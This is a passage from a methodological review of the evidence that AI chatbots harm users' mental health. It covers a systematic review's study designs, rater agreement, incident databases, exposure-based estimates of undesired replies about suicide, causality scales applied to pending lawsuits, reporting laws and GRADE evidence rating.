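Of the 119 papers, 40 (34 percent) are conceptual, including 32 general articles and 8 in the dependence and psychosis groups. Another 20 are labelled as vignette or benchmark studies, which contain data on chatbots but none on users. Together these make 60, about half of the literature.

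That sum is only approximate, because the 119 articles have 129 labels. An article that combined a vignette study with interviews would count among the 60 even though it has data on users. But the labels do set limits on the true number. Fifty-nine of them are for designs that collect new data about users, from interviews to experiments, so at most 59 articles contain such data. The other 70 labels are for conceptual work, vignettes and reviews. At most 70 articles can have only those labels, so at least 49 contain new data about users. The true number is therefore between 49 and 59 of the 119 articles, or 41 to 50 percent.

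By the same reasoning, at least 30 of the 36 articles on dependence and at least 12 of the 15 on overreliance have data about users. Only 7 to 11 of the 29 articles on mental health support do, and none of those on psychosis do.

The other half also includes tests with real results, such as vignette studies, so it would be wrong to call it speculation. If vignettes and benchmarks count as data, the share of articles with new data rises to between 58 and 66 percent. Anyone who quotes a proportion from this literature therefore has to say what the data are about.

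### Which claims the designs can support

The study designs support different parts of a claim such as "chatbots encourage self-harm". The 20 vignette and benchmark labels mark evidence that a model can produce a harmful reply. The two studies of patients' conversations provide evidence that chatbots produce such replies in real use. The five analyses of forum posts provide less direct evidence of this, because they rely on users' descriptions of what a chatbot wrote to them. Interviews, surveys and correlational studies can show that some users are unwell, or think a chatbot has made them unwell.

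At most seven articles, or 6 percent, used designs that can provide much evidence about cause. Five are labelled as experiments, one as a quasi-experiment (which compares groups without assigning people to them at random) and one as a study that followed the same people over time. Four of these seven labels are in the group on cognitive overreliance.

Diel and colleagues' verdicts on each group follow the same pattern. They consider the evidence on overreliance the strongest, because both experiments and correlational studies link using chatbots for mental tasks to worse performance afterwards. But studies of critical thinking contradict one another, and nobody has investigated the long-term effects. Much of the overreliance research is also about students and their work, which differs from what most people picture when they hear that chatbots harm mental health. Without the overreliance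 group, the share of articles with data about users falls to between 36 and 43 percent.

Research on chatbot dependence reports plenty of correlations, but few studies could establish whether heavy use causes loneliness or results from it. Many researchers adapted questionnaires from work on smartphone, internet or social media addiction, and nobody has checked the results against clinical assessments. Some of the questionnaires also mix emotional dependence with reliance on a chatbot for practical tasks, so a student who uses ChatGPT for every assignment could score as dependent without feeling any attachment to it. One survey of 1,000 users classified 76 percent of them as lightly to moderately dependent, but that figure is hard to interpret because the questionnaire's validity is uncertain.

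Diel and colleagues conclude that chatbots used for mental health support can "in principle" respond badly to people in crisis, but that the causal link between such replies and users' mental health "remains unresearched". Users may follow a bad reply, or they may recognise it as bad and ignore it. Vignette studies could also make a chatbot look safer than it is in use, because researchers usually begin each test in a new chat, whereas real users often have a long history with the chatbot, and replies can deteriorate over a long conversation.

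The general conceptual work is judged "speculative", and the work on psychosis "largely speculative and basic". The articles on psychosis mostly apply existing theories to cases that others had reported, many of them in the press. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), who reviewed media coverage of psychiatric harm linked to chatbots, note that such accounts are largely journalistic, without systematic clinical verification.

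### What the conceptual articles name

Diel and colleagues found 22 types of risk and harm in the 32 general conceptual articles, and counted how many articles mention each.

| Harm | Articles, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Data security and privacy | 13 |
| Hallucination (false information that a model presents as fact) | 12 |
| Bias and discrimination | 12 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong) | 9 |
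| Unsuitability for severe or high-risk cases | 9 |
| Inappropriate or harmful responses | 9 |
| Addiction and emotional dependence | 9 |
| Cognitive overreliance | 7 |

Even privacy appears in fewer than half of the articles. Some harms appear in only one, and five of those come from the same article, a warning by Allen Frances in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. The five are chatbots that go "rogue", an oversupply of chatbots that overwhelms users, the mining of private conversations for data, a lack of quality control and regulation, and the risk that patients come to identify with their illness. A catalogue that listed harms without article counts would make the oversupply of chatbots look as well established as hallucination.

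Like Hagendorff's ranking of topics in AI ethics, these counts measure how much attention each topic gets. Diel and colleagues write that sycophancy has been discussed thoroughly, but they found no research on how it affects users' symptoms. It is well established that chatbots hallucinate and show bias, but how often they do so when people ask about their mental health, and what happens to those people afterwards, is still speculative.

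The label "conceptual" also applies to the article, not to the harm it describes. For example, 13 articles argue that users may lose control of sensitive information, and none presents new data. But Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, a paper on privacy in language models, list leaks that have already happened, including more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok that became accessible through public links. The exposure of private chats has therefore been observed, but the list contains no evidence on whether it has damaged anyone's mental health.

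### How firm the counts are

The raters often disagreed about which articles to include. Diel and colleagues measure this with kappa, a statistic for how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If *P*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often they say yes, then

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The raters' kappa was 0.44, conventionally called "moderate", although they disagreed on only 78 articles (2.4 percent).

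A simplified example with two raters and invented numbers shows how both figures can be right. The raters read 1,000 records. They both include 10, each includes another 12 that the other rejects, and they both reject the remaining 966. They agree on 97.6 percent of the records. But each rater includes only 2.2 percent of the records, so they would agree by chance on 0.022² + 0.978², or 95.7 percent. Kappa is (0.976 − 0.957) / (1 − 0.957), or 0.44.

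Diel and colleagues attribute their low score to this effect, and kappa does drop when nearly every record is an obvious rejection. The score still matters, because easy agreement about irrelevant papers does not make the choice among relevant ones more reliable. In the example, the raters agreed on only 10 of the 34 records that at least one of them wanted to include.

Of the 78 disagreements, 43 were about whether an article focused enough on harm, typically a conceptual article that also discussed benefits. The conceptual share is therefore the least certain number in the review. If a stricter team had left out 20 of the 40 conceptual articles, the share would have fallen from 34 to 20 percent, and if a more lenient team had included 20 more, it would have risen to 43 percent. The kappa measures agreement only on which articles to include, not on how their study designs were labelled.

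The review does not assess the quality of the studies it includes. It gives a careful experiment and a sloppy one the same label, so the table shows what kinds of study exist but not how reliable they are. A few counts are also inconsistent. The section on dependence reports three surveys in one place and four in another, and the number of studies of patients' conversations changes from two to three. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall findings.

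The statement about randomised trials is a more serious problem. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment. Diel and colleagues write in their limitations that such trials are often not ethically feasible in research on harm and that they identified none. Yet in their section on dependence they describe "a randomized controlled trial with 981 participants" and use its result as one reason to think that users' own dispositions matter. Someone who read only the limitations would conclude that no such trial exists.

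Researchers can randomise ordinary chatbot use, though they cannot assign people to a chatbot that encourages suicide. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people, some of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with a chatbot. The researchers asked participants about their well-being two to three weeks later.

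The search is also a year old, and its count for psychosis is the most out of date. Diel and colleagues found six conceptual articles, one benchmark and nothing on patients. Since then, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, have searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Mental illness and AI chatbots*, Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, published a case with excerpts from the patient's chats, and *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports from affected people and those close to them. A new count would therefore include data on users, but it might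 still include very little on cause. *Characterizing the spiral*, a narrative review of delusions linked to AI, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused the delusions.

### Studies of chatbots meant to help

Diel and colleagues excluded articles that were mainly about benefits, even if they also discussed harm. This keeps the review focused, but it may exclude some of the best evidence. A trial of a therapy chatbot has participants, follow-up and perhaps a control group. If its researchers recorded who got worse, it would be a better source on harm than most of the 119 articles.

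Researchers who test chatbots meant to help people seldom seem to look for harm. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* covers 132 peer-reviewed empirical studies up to July 2025. People used the system as clients would in only 36 of them. Half of those 36 studies had 42 participants or fewer, 26 had no control group, and 35 recruited people without a diagnosed mental disorder. Twelve measured clinical outcomes, while 23 measured the user's experience, such as whether people liked the chatbot. Only 18 percent of studies had a safety protocol for detecting users at risk, and 16 percent had one for potentially harmful content.

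Smaller reviews describe a similar situation. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* covers 20 studies. Three briefly mentioned possible harms, and none systematically audited the chatbot's safety for high-risk users. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbot Interventions*, which is limited to purpose-built chatbots, found 21 studies among 1,899 records. Most of the 21 studies were of early-stage products. In *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, Bucher, Egger and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of language models in mental health care. Most examined whether the technology worked, and only a few examined whether patients improved. These reviews probably share some studies, so their totals cannot be added together.

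Researchers who study harm in mental health support mostly test chatbots without users, while those who study benefit test them with users but rarely measure harm. Neither group has done much to find out how many users get worse, although the question is relevant to both.

### Counts outside mental health

The closest equivalent is a review from computer science education. In *Beyond the Benefits*, Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 224 papers on harms from generative AI in university computing courses, most often from chat models such as ChatGPT. They noticed that many papers described harms hypothetically. For example, an instructor might write that students will develop misconceptions from a chatbot's faulty code, without checking whether any did. So they coded each paper by the strongest evidence it gave for any harm, from speculation through informal observation to measurement.

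They conclude that many of the harms lack sufficient empirical support. Cognitive harms, such as shallow learning, were the best supported, with evidence for 28.2 percent of them. For cheating and plagiarism, one of the most common worries, only 8.4 percent of papers presented measured evidence.

For two reasons, the method probably makes this literature look more empirical than it is. A paper that measures one harm and speculates about five others counts as measured. The stated grounds for excluding a paper also included a lack of evidence, which should have removed some of the most speculative papers before the counting began. Bernstein and colleagues also count benchmarks as measured evidence. They cite one in which GPT-4 scored 99.5 and 94.4 percent on two introductory programming exams. Those scores show that students could use GPT-4 to cheat, but they don't show whether any student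 has done so.

Bernstein and colleagues' raters agreed more closely than Diel and colleagues' raters, with a kappa of 0.84 when applying the exclusion criteria and 0.69 when deciding whether a paper discussed or demonstrated harm. Some of the difference may arise because Bernstein and colleagues kept 13 percent of their records and Diel and colleagues about 4 percent, and kappa tends to be lower when raters reject nearly everything. In both reviews, though, the raters had trouble deciding what counts as a paper about harm.

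Mireshghallah and Li did a larger count of research on AI and privacy, sorting 1,322 papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 by topic. They found that 92 percent dealt either with models that memorise their training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. Less than 8 percent covered the other dangers in their scheme, such as a model that works out a stranger's location from an innocent photograph or an AI agent that passes private files to an attacker. The count does not show how many of the papers contain data on people whose privacy suffered.

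There appears to be no published count of how many papers on misinformation or bias contain data on users and how many only speculate. Chen and colleagues came closest by recording the study design of every paper in their review, including those on misinformation and bias. Companion apps have no separate count either. The dependence group in Diel and colleagues' review partly overlaps with this topic, but it also includes general-purpose chatbots, and nearly half of its labels are for correlational studies that measured people only once.

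## What incident databases can show

Research papers contain little about people who came to harm after talking to a chatbot. Editors of incident databases start with reports of things that went wrong and record each one as an entry, so a claim supported by an entry has at least one reported case. How much that case can establish depends on how it entered the database and whether anyone has investigated it.

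### From an event to an entry

On 1 October 2024, a student stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich. Almost two years later, as his trial for attempted murder approached, a Swiss news site, citing the indictment, reported that he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The article became incident 1691 in the AI Incident Database, under a title stating that ChatGPT "was reportedly used". Until the indictment came out, reporters probably had no reason to mention AI, so nobody could have submitted the attack as an AI incident. The boys' injuries are beyond doubt, but a news report's summary of an indictment is weak evidence of what the chatbot wrote or whether the attack would have gone differently without it.

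Most entries begin when somebody reads an article and submits it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. An editor decides whether each report describes an alleged harm or near harm involving AI, and whether it belongs to an incident already in the database. The editor adds reports about existing incidents under their existing numbers and gives each new incident a new number. By September 2026, the numbering had reached 1697.

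Deciding what counts as one incident can be hard. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could count as one incident or as one per family, and nobody can say exactly when it began or ended. Counting is even harder with chatbots because the same fault can affect thousands of users. To deal with this, the database's editors use the term "variant" for an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes software intended to take over some of the editors' work by matching new reports to existing incidents.

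The OECD's monitor has language models do most of the editing. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process runs like this:

1. A news-monitoring service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes in the events tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day.
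2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models label each article separately. If most of an event's articles get a different label from the event, the event takes the articles' label.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles, and fills in details such as the type and severity of harm.
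5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether any of them covers the same event. If none does, the monitor gains a new entry.

The OECD's system adds articles to an entry for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events, and that it does not verify what the articles report. Lawsuits are especially likely to produce duplicates, since newspapers may cover a death, the complaint, the company's reply and a hearing over many months.

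When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two collections, the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents. The monitor's larger totals can be a misleading measure of how complete it is. When they searched it for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matching entries. Many were duplicates, or articles about a general pattern with no particular victim. After they removed these, three cases remained.

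### Which harms get in

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to reach a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. That record must reach someone who reports it, the database's contributors or software must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

Small differences at each filter compound because the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dramatic harm has a 90 percent chance of passing each of the six filters and a quiet one has a 50 percent chance. The dramatic harm reaches the database 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶) and the quiet one 1.6 percent (0.5⁶). If both kinds were equally common, the database would contain about 34 times as many dramatic harms as quiet ones.

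Incident databases are most likely to include harms that are sudden, shocking and obviously connected to AI, particularly if the victim speaks English and has the means to be heard. One example is a chatbot's outrageous reply that spreads on social media. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes for years in a country where few people speak English. No journalist covers it, and the company eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

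Many of the harms people fear from chatbots resemble the credit-scoring case. If a man spends his evenings with a companion app and gradually stops seeing his friends, the harm has no specific date, and he may not consider it a harm. Paeth and colleagues say that their database accepts harms spread across society, but that these are the hardest to analyse because the effect may be impossible to observe in any one person.

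Press attention also changes over time. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the AI Incident Database's founding paper, noted that the incidents with the most reports tend to be more damaging or sensational. The OECD sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes and found that some take up a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking share. A rising count may therefore mean that a harm has become more common, that more people use the technology, or that editors have become interested in the subject.

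A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that a slow or private harm has not occurred, but stronger evidence when the harm would have made headlines. If a bank's chatbot had emptied thousands of accounts in Britain or the United States, both databases would almost certainly list it.

### What the entries contain

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined the AI Incident Database with the repository that Abercrombie and colleagues had used, and kept 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They excluded the OECD's monitor because it is curated automatically. Two of the researchers read every incident and coded it for who was harmed, the kind of harm and what had gone wrong.

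The most common failure was malicious use, in 198 incidents, or 40 percent. Many of these involved deepfakes, which are fake images or recordings of real people. Hallucination appeared in 56 incidents and failed safety guardrails in 13. Most of the victims had not been using the AI system at all. These findings cover generative AI in general. Only 219 of the incidents involved systems that produce text, and those systems include more than chatbots. Li and colleagues expect psychological addiction and isolation, which build up in users over time, to be largely missing from such data.

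Not all of the 499 incidents can be counted as observed harms. Where a report left it unclear whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues imagined the worst case and coded that. In one incident, a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down. The coders could not know whether this was the wrong decision, so they assumed that it was and that the owner had suffered significant harm. The rule helps coders sort risks consistently, but it also leads them to record some anticipated harms as observed.

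In the abstract of their preprint, Li and colleagues described most incidents as "caused by use-related issues", but they changed this to "associated with use-related failures" in the published version. The more cautious wording is sensible because a news report rarely contains enough information to trace a harm to one failure.

Requiring access to the conversation itself is one way to get firmer evidence. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources, and kept only those that involved a text-based system and had all or a large part of the conversation publicly available and credible. That left 68 conversations. The collection has 136 examples because it also contains a rewritten, harmless version of each.

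Those 68 conversations are good evidence that chatbots produce bad replies outside the laboratory, although users provoked some of the replies on purpose. The conversations can also be used to test remedies. Le Jeune and colleagues replayed them through ten moderation systems, and three widely used commercial ones flagged between 10 and 49 percent of the bad conversations.

RealHarm's examples are much weaker evidence of harm to users than of harm to the company that runs the chatbot, which is the dataset's focus. Nearly 90 percent of the incidents damaged the company's reputation. A typical example is Microsoft's Tay, which denied the Holocaust when a user asked about it. The phrase "real-world harm" in the dataset's description does not justify cataloguing its examples as injuries to users.

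### Fraud and other harms that the lists underplay

Incident databases are better at revealing harms that the lists neglect. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, compares the AI Incident Database with the risks that developers and researchers warn about. The developers' warnings came from model cards, the descriptions that people publish with their models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96 percent of those sections were exact copies of others. Most still contained the unfilled template. After removing duplicates, Rao and colleagues had a catalogue of 2,863 risks.

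For researchers' views, they used an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, with 967 risks. They had a language model sort the developers' warnings and 869 incidents into the Repository's domains, and counted every one of the developers' 37,401 mentions, including repeats. Five of the seven domains show how far the sources differ:

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
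|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15 percent of recorded incidents. The 2021 Weidinger catalogue marked these harms as anticipated, which was reasonable then. They are now among the best-documented harms from AI, so a catalogue that still marked them as anticipated would be wrong.

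The size of the gap should be interpreted with some caution. A list of risks normally names each danger once, however common it is, so its percentages should not be expected to match a database's. Researchers' 17 percent for malicious use is also fairly close to the 22 percent in the incidents. The developers' 4 percent is harder to justify, although a person who publishes a model may see fraud as someone else's responsibility. A deepfake scam with a named victim is also the sort of story that passes all six filters, whereas overreliance hardly ever does. Rao and colleagues similarly defend the researchers on the grounds that slow, society-wide harms take longer to appear and seldom reach the news.

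The finding also applies less broadly to conversational AI, because "manipulation" in this category means malicious people using AI to deceive others, not a chatbot steering its own user. Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the leading failure for systems producing images, video or audio, while hallucination was prominent for text. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much fraud involves chatbots.

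We also cannot tell how often AI fraud succeeds, because criminals do not report how many people they target and failed attempts mostly go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to their use, and concluded that the data were insufficient.

### Four million replies and a handful of cases

A count of incidents is hard to interpret without the exposure, meaning the number of people, conversations or uses in which the harm could have occurred. If recorded cases double while use triples, each use has probably become safer. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate incident counts from exposure, with chatbots and self-harm as their main example.

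They first define the question in a format they call SORT: subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The subject is conversations between American users and conversational AI systems. The opportunity is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the system encouraging these or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. They therefore count conversations with a bad reply, whether or not the user came to harm.

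They then estimate both harm and exposure with the best evidence available, which they sort into four tiers:

| Tier | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement, such as a complete official register |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined |
| 3 | A range from experts |
| 4 | None: the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree |

A tier 4 result still has some value, since it tells regulators that nobody has the data.

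Incident databases were of little use to Mengesha and colleagues. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two full matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Both 2024 entries were individual suicides. Of the twelve from 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were reports of safety tests, and three were about wider patterns. The model's count of harms for 2025 was still between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two of the pattern entries. One of these was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, which isn't a count of harmful replies. Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a minimum for the true number, but ten thousand is too high a minimum when the entries include only six individual cases.

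Mengesha and colleagues based their main estimate on tier 2, mainly on figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. The company reported that around 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all American chatbot users, whose number they put at about 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million by December 2025. For December 2025, that gives about 365,000 users a week, or roughly 1.6 million conversations in the month.

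OpenAI had also reported how often its models gave "undesired" responses in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these results, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60 percent of replies were undesired until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. Adding up the months gives the yearly totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |
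| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Undesired replies per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The rates in the last row are 2.4 / 4 and 4 / 12. The 2025 rate is about 0.56 times the 2024 rate, so the risk per conversation fell by 44 percent while the number of bad replies rose by two thirds. The paper prints this step as "3/1.7 = 0.55", which inverts the division, but its conclusion is right. Mengesha and colleagues call the trend "mitigating", their term for growing exposure with less harm per use. They give this label medium confidence, and it has a probability of 59 percent in a simulation with roughly guessed error margins.

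The 0.60 only restates the assumption that 60 percent of replies were undesired throughout 2024. The 0.15 percent doesn't affect either rate, because it appears in both the number of bad replies and the number of conversations and cancels out. The whole improvement therefore comes from OpenAI's test results and from the growth in users towards the end of 2025, when the newer models were in service.

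Those tests used conversations that OpenAI described as challenging. Ordinary conversations about suicide may be easier to handle, in which case 60 percent is too high. If the true share were a tenth as large in every month, the totals would drop to 240,000 and 400,000, but the rate would still fall by 44 percent. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the trend is more reliable than the totals. But the trend also depends on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behaved and improved like OpenAI's. They acknowledge this and single out companion apps, which attract teenagers and tend to validate whatever a user thinks.

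Medium confidence seems too high for an estimate that relies so heavily on one company's account of its own products. Nobody followed up with the users in those conversations, so the four million undesired replies may have led to many injuries or few.

### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

When an entry does concern a particular death, someone still has to decide whether the chatbot contributed to it. Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, usually without proof, and an assessor has to judge each one. A widely used set of categories for these judgments, the WHO-UMC system, comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden.

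| Category | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, illness and other drugs cannot explain the event, and it eases when the patient stops the drug. It is a recognisable drug effect and, if a check is necessary, returns when the patient restarts |
| Probable | The timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the event eases when the patient stops |
| Possible | The timing fits, but illness or other drugs could also explain the event |
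| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data or is still examining them |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can complete it |

The Naranjo scale, which Canadian researchers published in 1981, turns a similar judgement into a score. The assessor answers ten questions, each scored from −1 to +2. A total of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means it probably did, and 1 to 4 means it possibly did. At 0 or below, the link is doubtful.

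In the best-known chatbot case, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after long use of ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, and that the company put engagement before safety (Fortune, 2025).

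OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its reply, covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also says he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. These are also one party's assertions, and a court has yet to test them.

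Here is how the Naranjo questions might apply, for illustration only:

| Question, adapted to a chatbot | Answer on what is public | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Did the event come after the exposure? | Yes | +2 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | Yes, if OpenAI's account is right | −1 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | Yes | +1 |
| The other seven questions | Unknown or not applicable | 0 |
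| Total | | 2 |

A score of 2 means "possible". If an assessor instead concluded that no other cause could explain the death, the second answer would earn 2 points, raising the total to 5 and the link to "probable". Under the WHO-UMC categories, the link would similarly be "possible" on OpenAI's account, or "conditional" while the evidence is still coming in.

The scale fits chatbots badly in some respects. Several questions are about stopping the drug, restarting it or giving a placebo, and nobody can answer those after a death. It also treats other causes as alternatives to the drug, whereas suicide usually has several causes that act together. A bad reply may most affect someone who was already suicidal. Still, applying the scale makes the disagreement specific. An assessor would want the full chat history, medical records and testimony about the boy's life before ChatGPT, which a lawsuit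 can produce but a newspaper usually cannot obtain.

Attribution may be easier when the harm is physical. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication. These are also still allegations, but if the chat history contains such a schedule and she followed it, the link between the reply and her death would be a danger that doctors already understand.

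The number of cases has grown quickly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court now handles the Raine case together with eleven others. The motion to combine them describes eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By August 2026 the judge had approved lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, four more people or families sued in San Francisco, and eight state attorneys general filed their own suits (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had sued in June.

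None of this is a finding that a chatbot caused a death. The reported rulings concern procedure. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge declined to pause a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. The judge doubted that a related state case would settle every issue (Daily Journal, 2026), which has no bearing on what ChatGPT did. Settlements also leave the causal question open, because they normally end a case before a court decides who was right. Character.AI, which runs a companion app, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. An editor can record these cases as observed deaths with alleged AI involvement, and should change the wording if a court makes a finding.

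### What companies have to report

Databases would depend less on journalists if companies had to report incidents themselves. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the laws as of May 2026 and found few such requirements.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, a legal category based mainly on what a system is for. Article 55 adds a reporting duty for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. The Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

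California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies only to a few developers of the most advanced models. It covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act is similarly narrow and takes effect in January 2027. Neither requires public disclosure. A single suicide after conversations with a chatbot would normally fall outside both. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reports of AI incidents.

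## How GRADE rates evidence, and what must change for harm claims

An editor with a lawsuit, two surveys and a trial on the same claim has to combine them into one judgement. Guideline panels in medicine have the same problem, and many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The GRADE Working Group formed in 2000, partly because health care had too many competing grading systems. According to the group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use the method.

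Guyatt explains in *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025) that twenty years of papers had left the GRADE guidance badly organised and partly out of date. He and his colleagues therefore set out the essentials in Core GRADE, a series of seven articles in the *BMJ*.

### A question narrow enough to rate

The claim "Chatbots harm mental health" is too vague to rate. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) begins with a question in four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. In questions about harm, the intervention is replaced by an exposure, meaning the thing people encounter. For example, GRADE could rate the evidence on whether adults who live alone (population) and use a companion app daily (exposure) are lonelier after three months (outcome) than similar adults who don't use one (comparison).

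Whether an app seems harmful can depend on what it is compared with. An evening with a companion app may leave someone lonelier than an evening with friends, but less lonely than an evening alone.

Raters also have to decide what their certainty is about. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lets them rate certainty about whether there is any effect at all or whether the effect is large enough to matter. For the second option they need a minimal important difference, the smallest change that the people affected would consider important. The rating then expresses how certain they are that the true effect lies on one side of the chosen threshold, or within a given range. Raters can therefore have high certainty that a chatbot does little or no harm.

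Next, reviewers collect every study they can find on the question, because GRADE rates all the evidence on an outcome together. For example, raters who read only the four popular papers on beta amyloid in muscle would have found that they all agreed.

### Where the rating starts

Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", while evidence from studies without randomisation starts at "low" because the groups may have differed beforehand in ways that statistical adjustment cannot fully remove. For example, if lonely people are more likely to install a companion app, a survey will show that users are lonelier than non-users even if the app has no effect.

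A case series describes only people who had the exposure. It also starts at "low", but nearly always drops to "very low" because it has no comparison group. For questions of cause, the entries in an incident database are a case series at best.

*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes an exception for harms that practically never occur without the exposure. Its example is a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy as outpatients. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 were hospitalised with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. Such events are rare in any 30-day period without the procedure, so the study is as good as a rigorous trial for this purpose. Leaks of chatbot conversations fit the exception because they cannot happen without chatbot use, but suicide, insomnia and loneliness do not, because all three were common before chatbots existed.

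### Five reasons to rate down

**Risk of bias** covers flaws in how researchers ran a study. Participants in a trial of a companion app know whether they have the app, and those who feel worse may stop filling in questionnaires. Survey respondents may misremember how much they use a chatbot.

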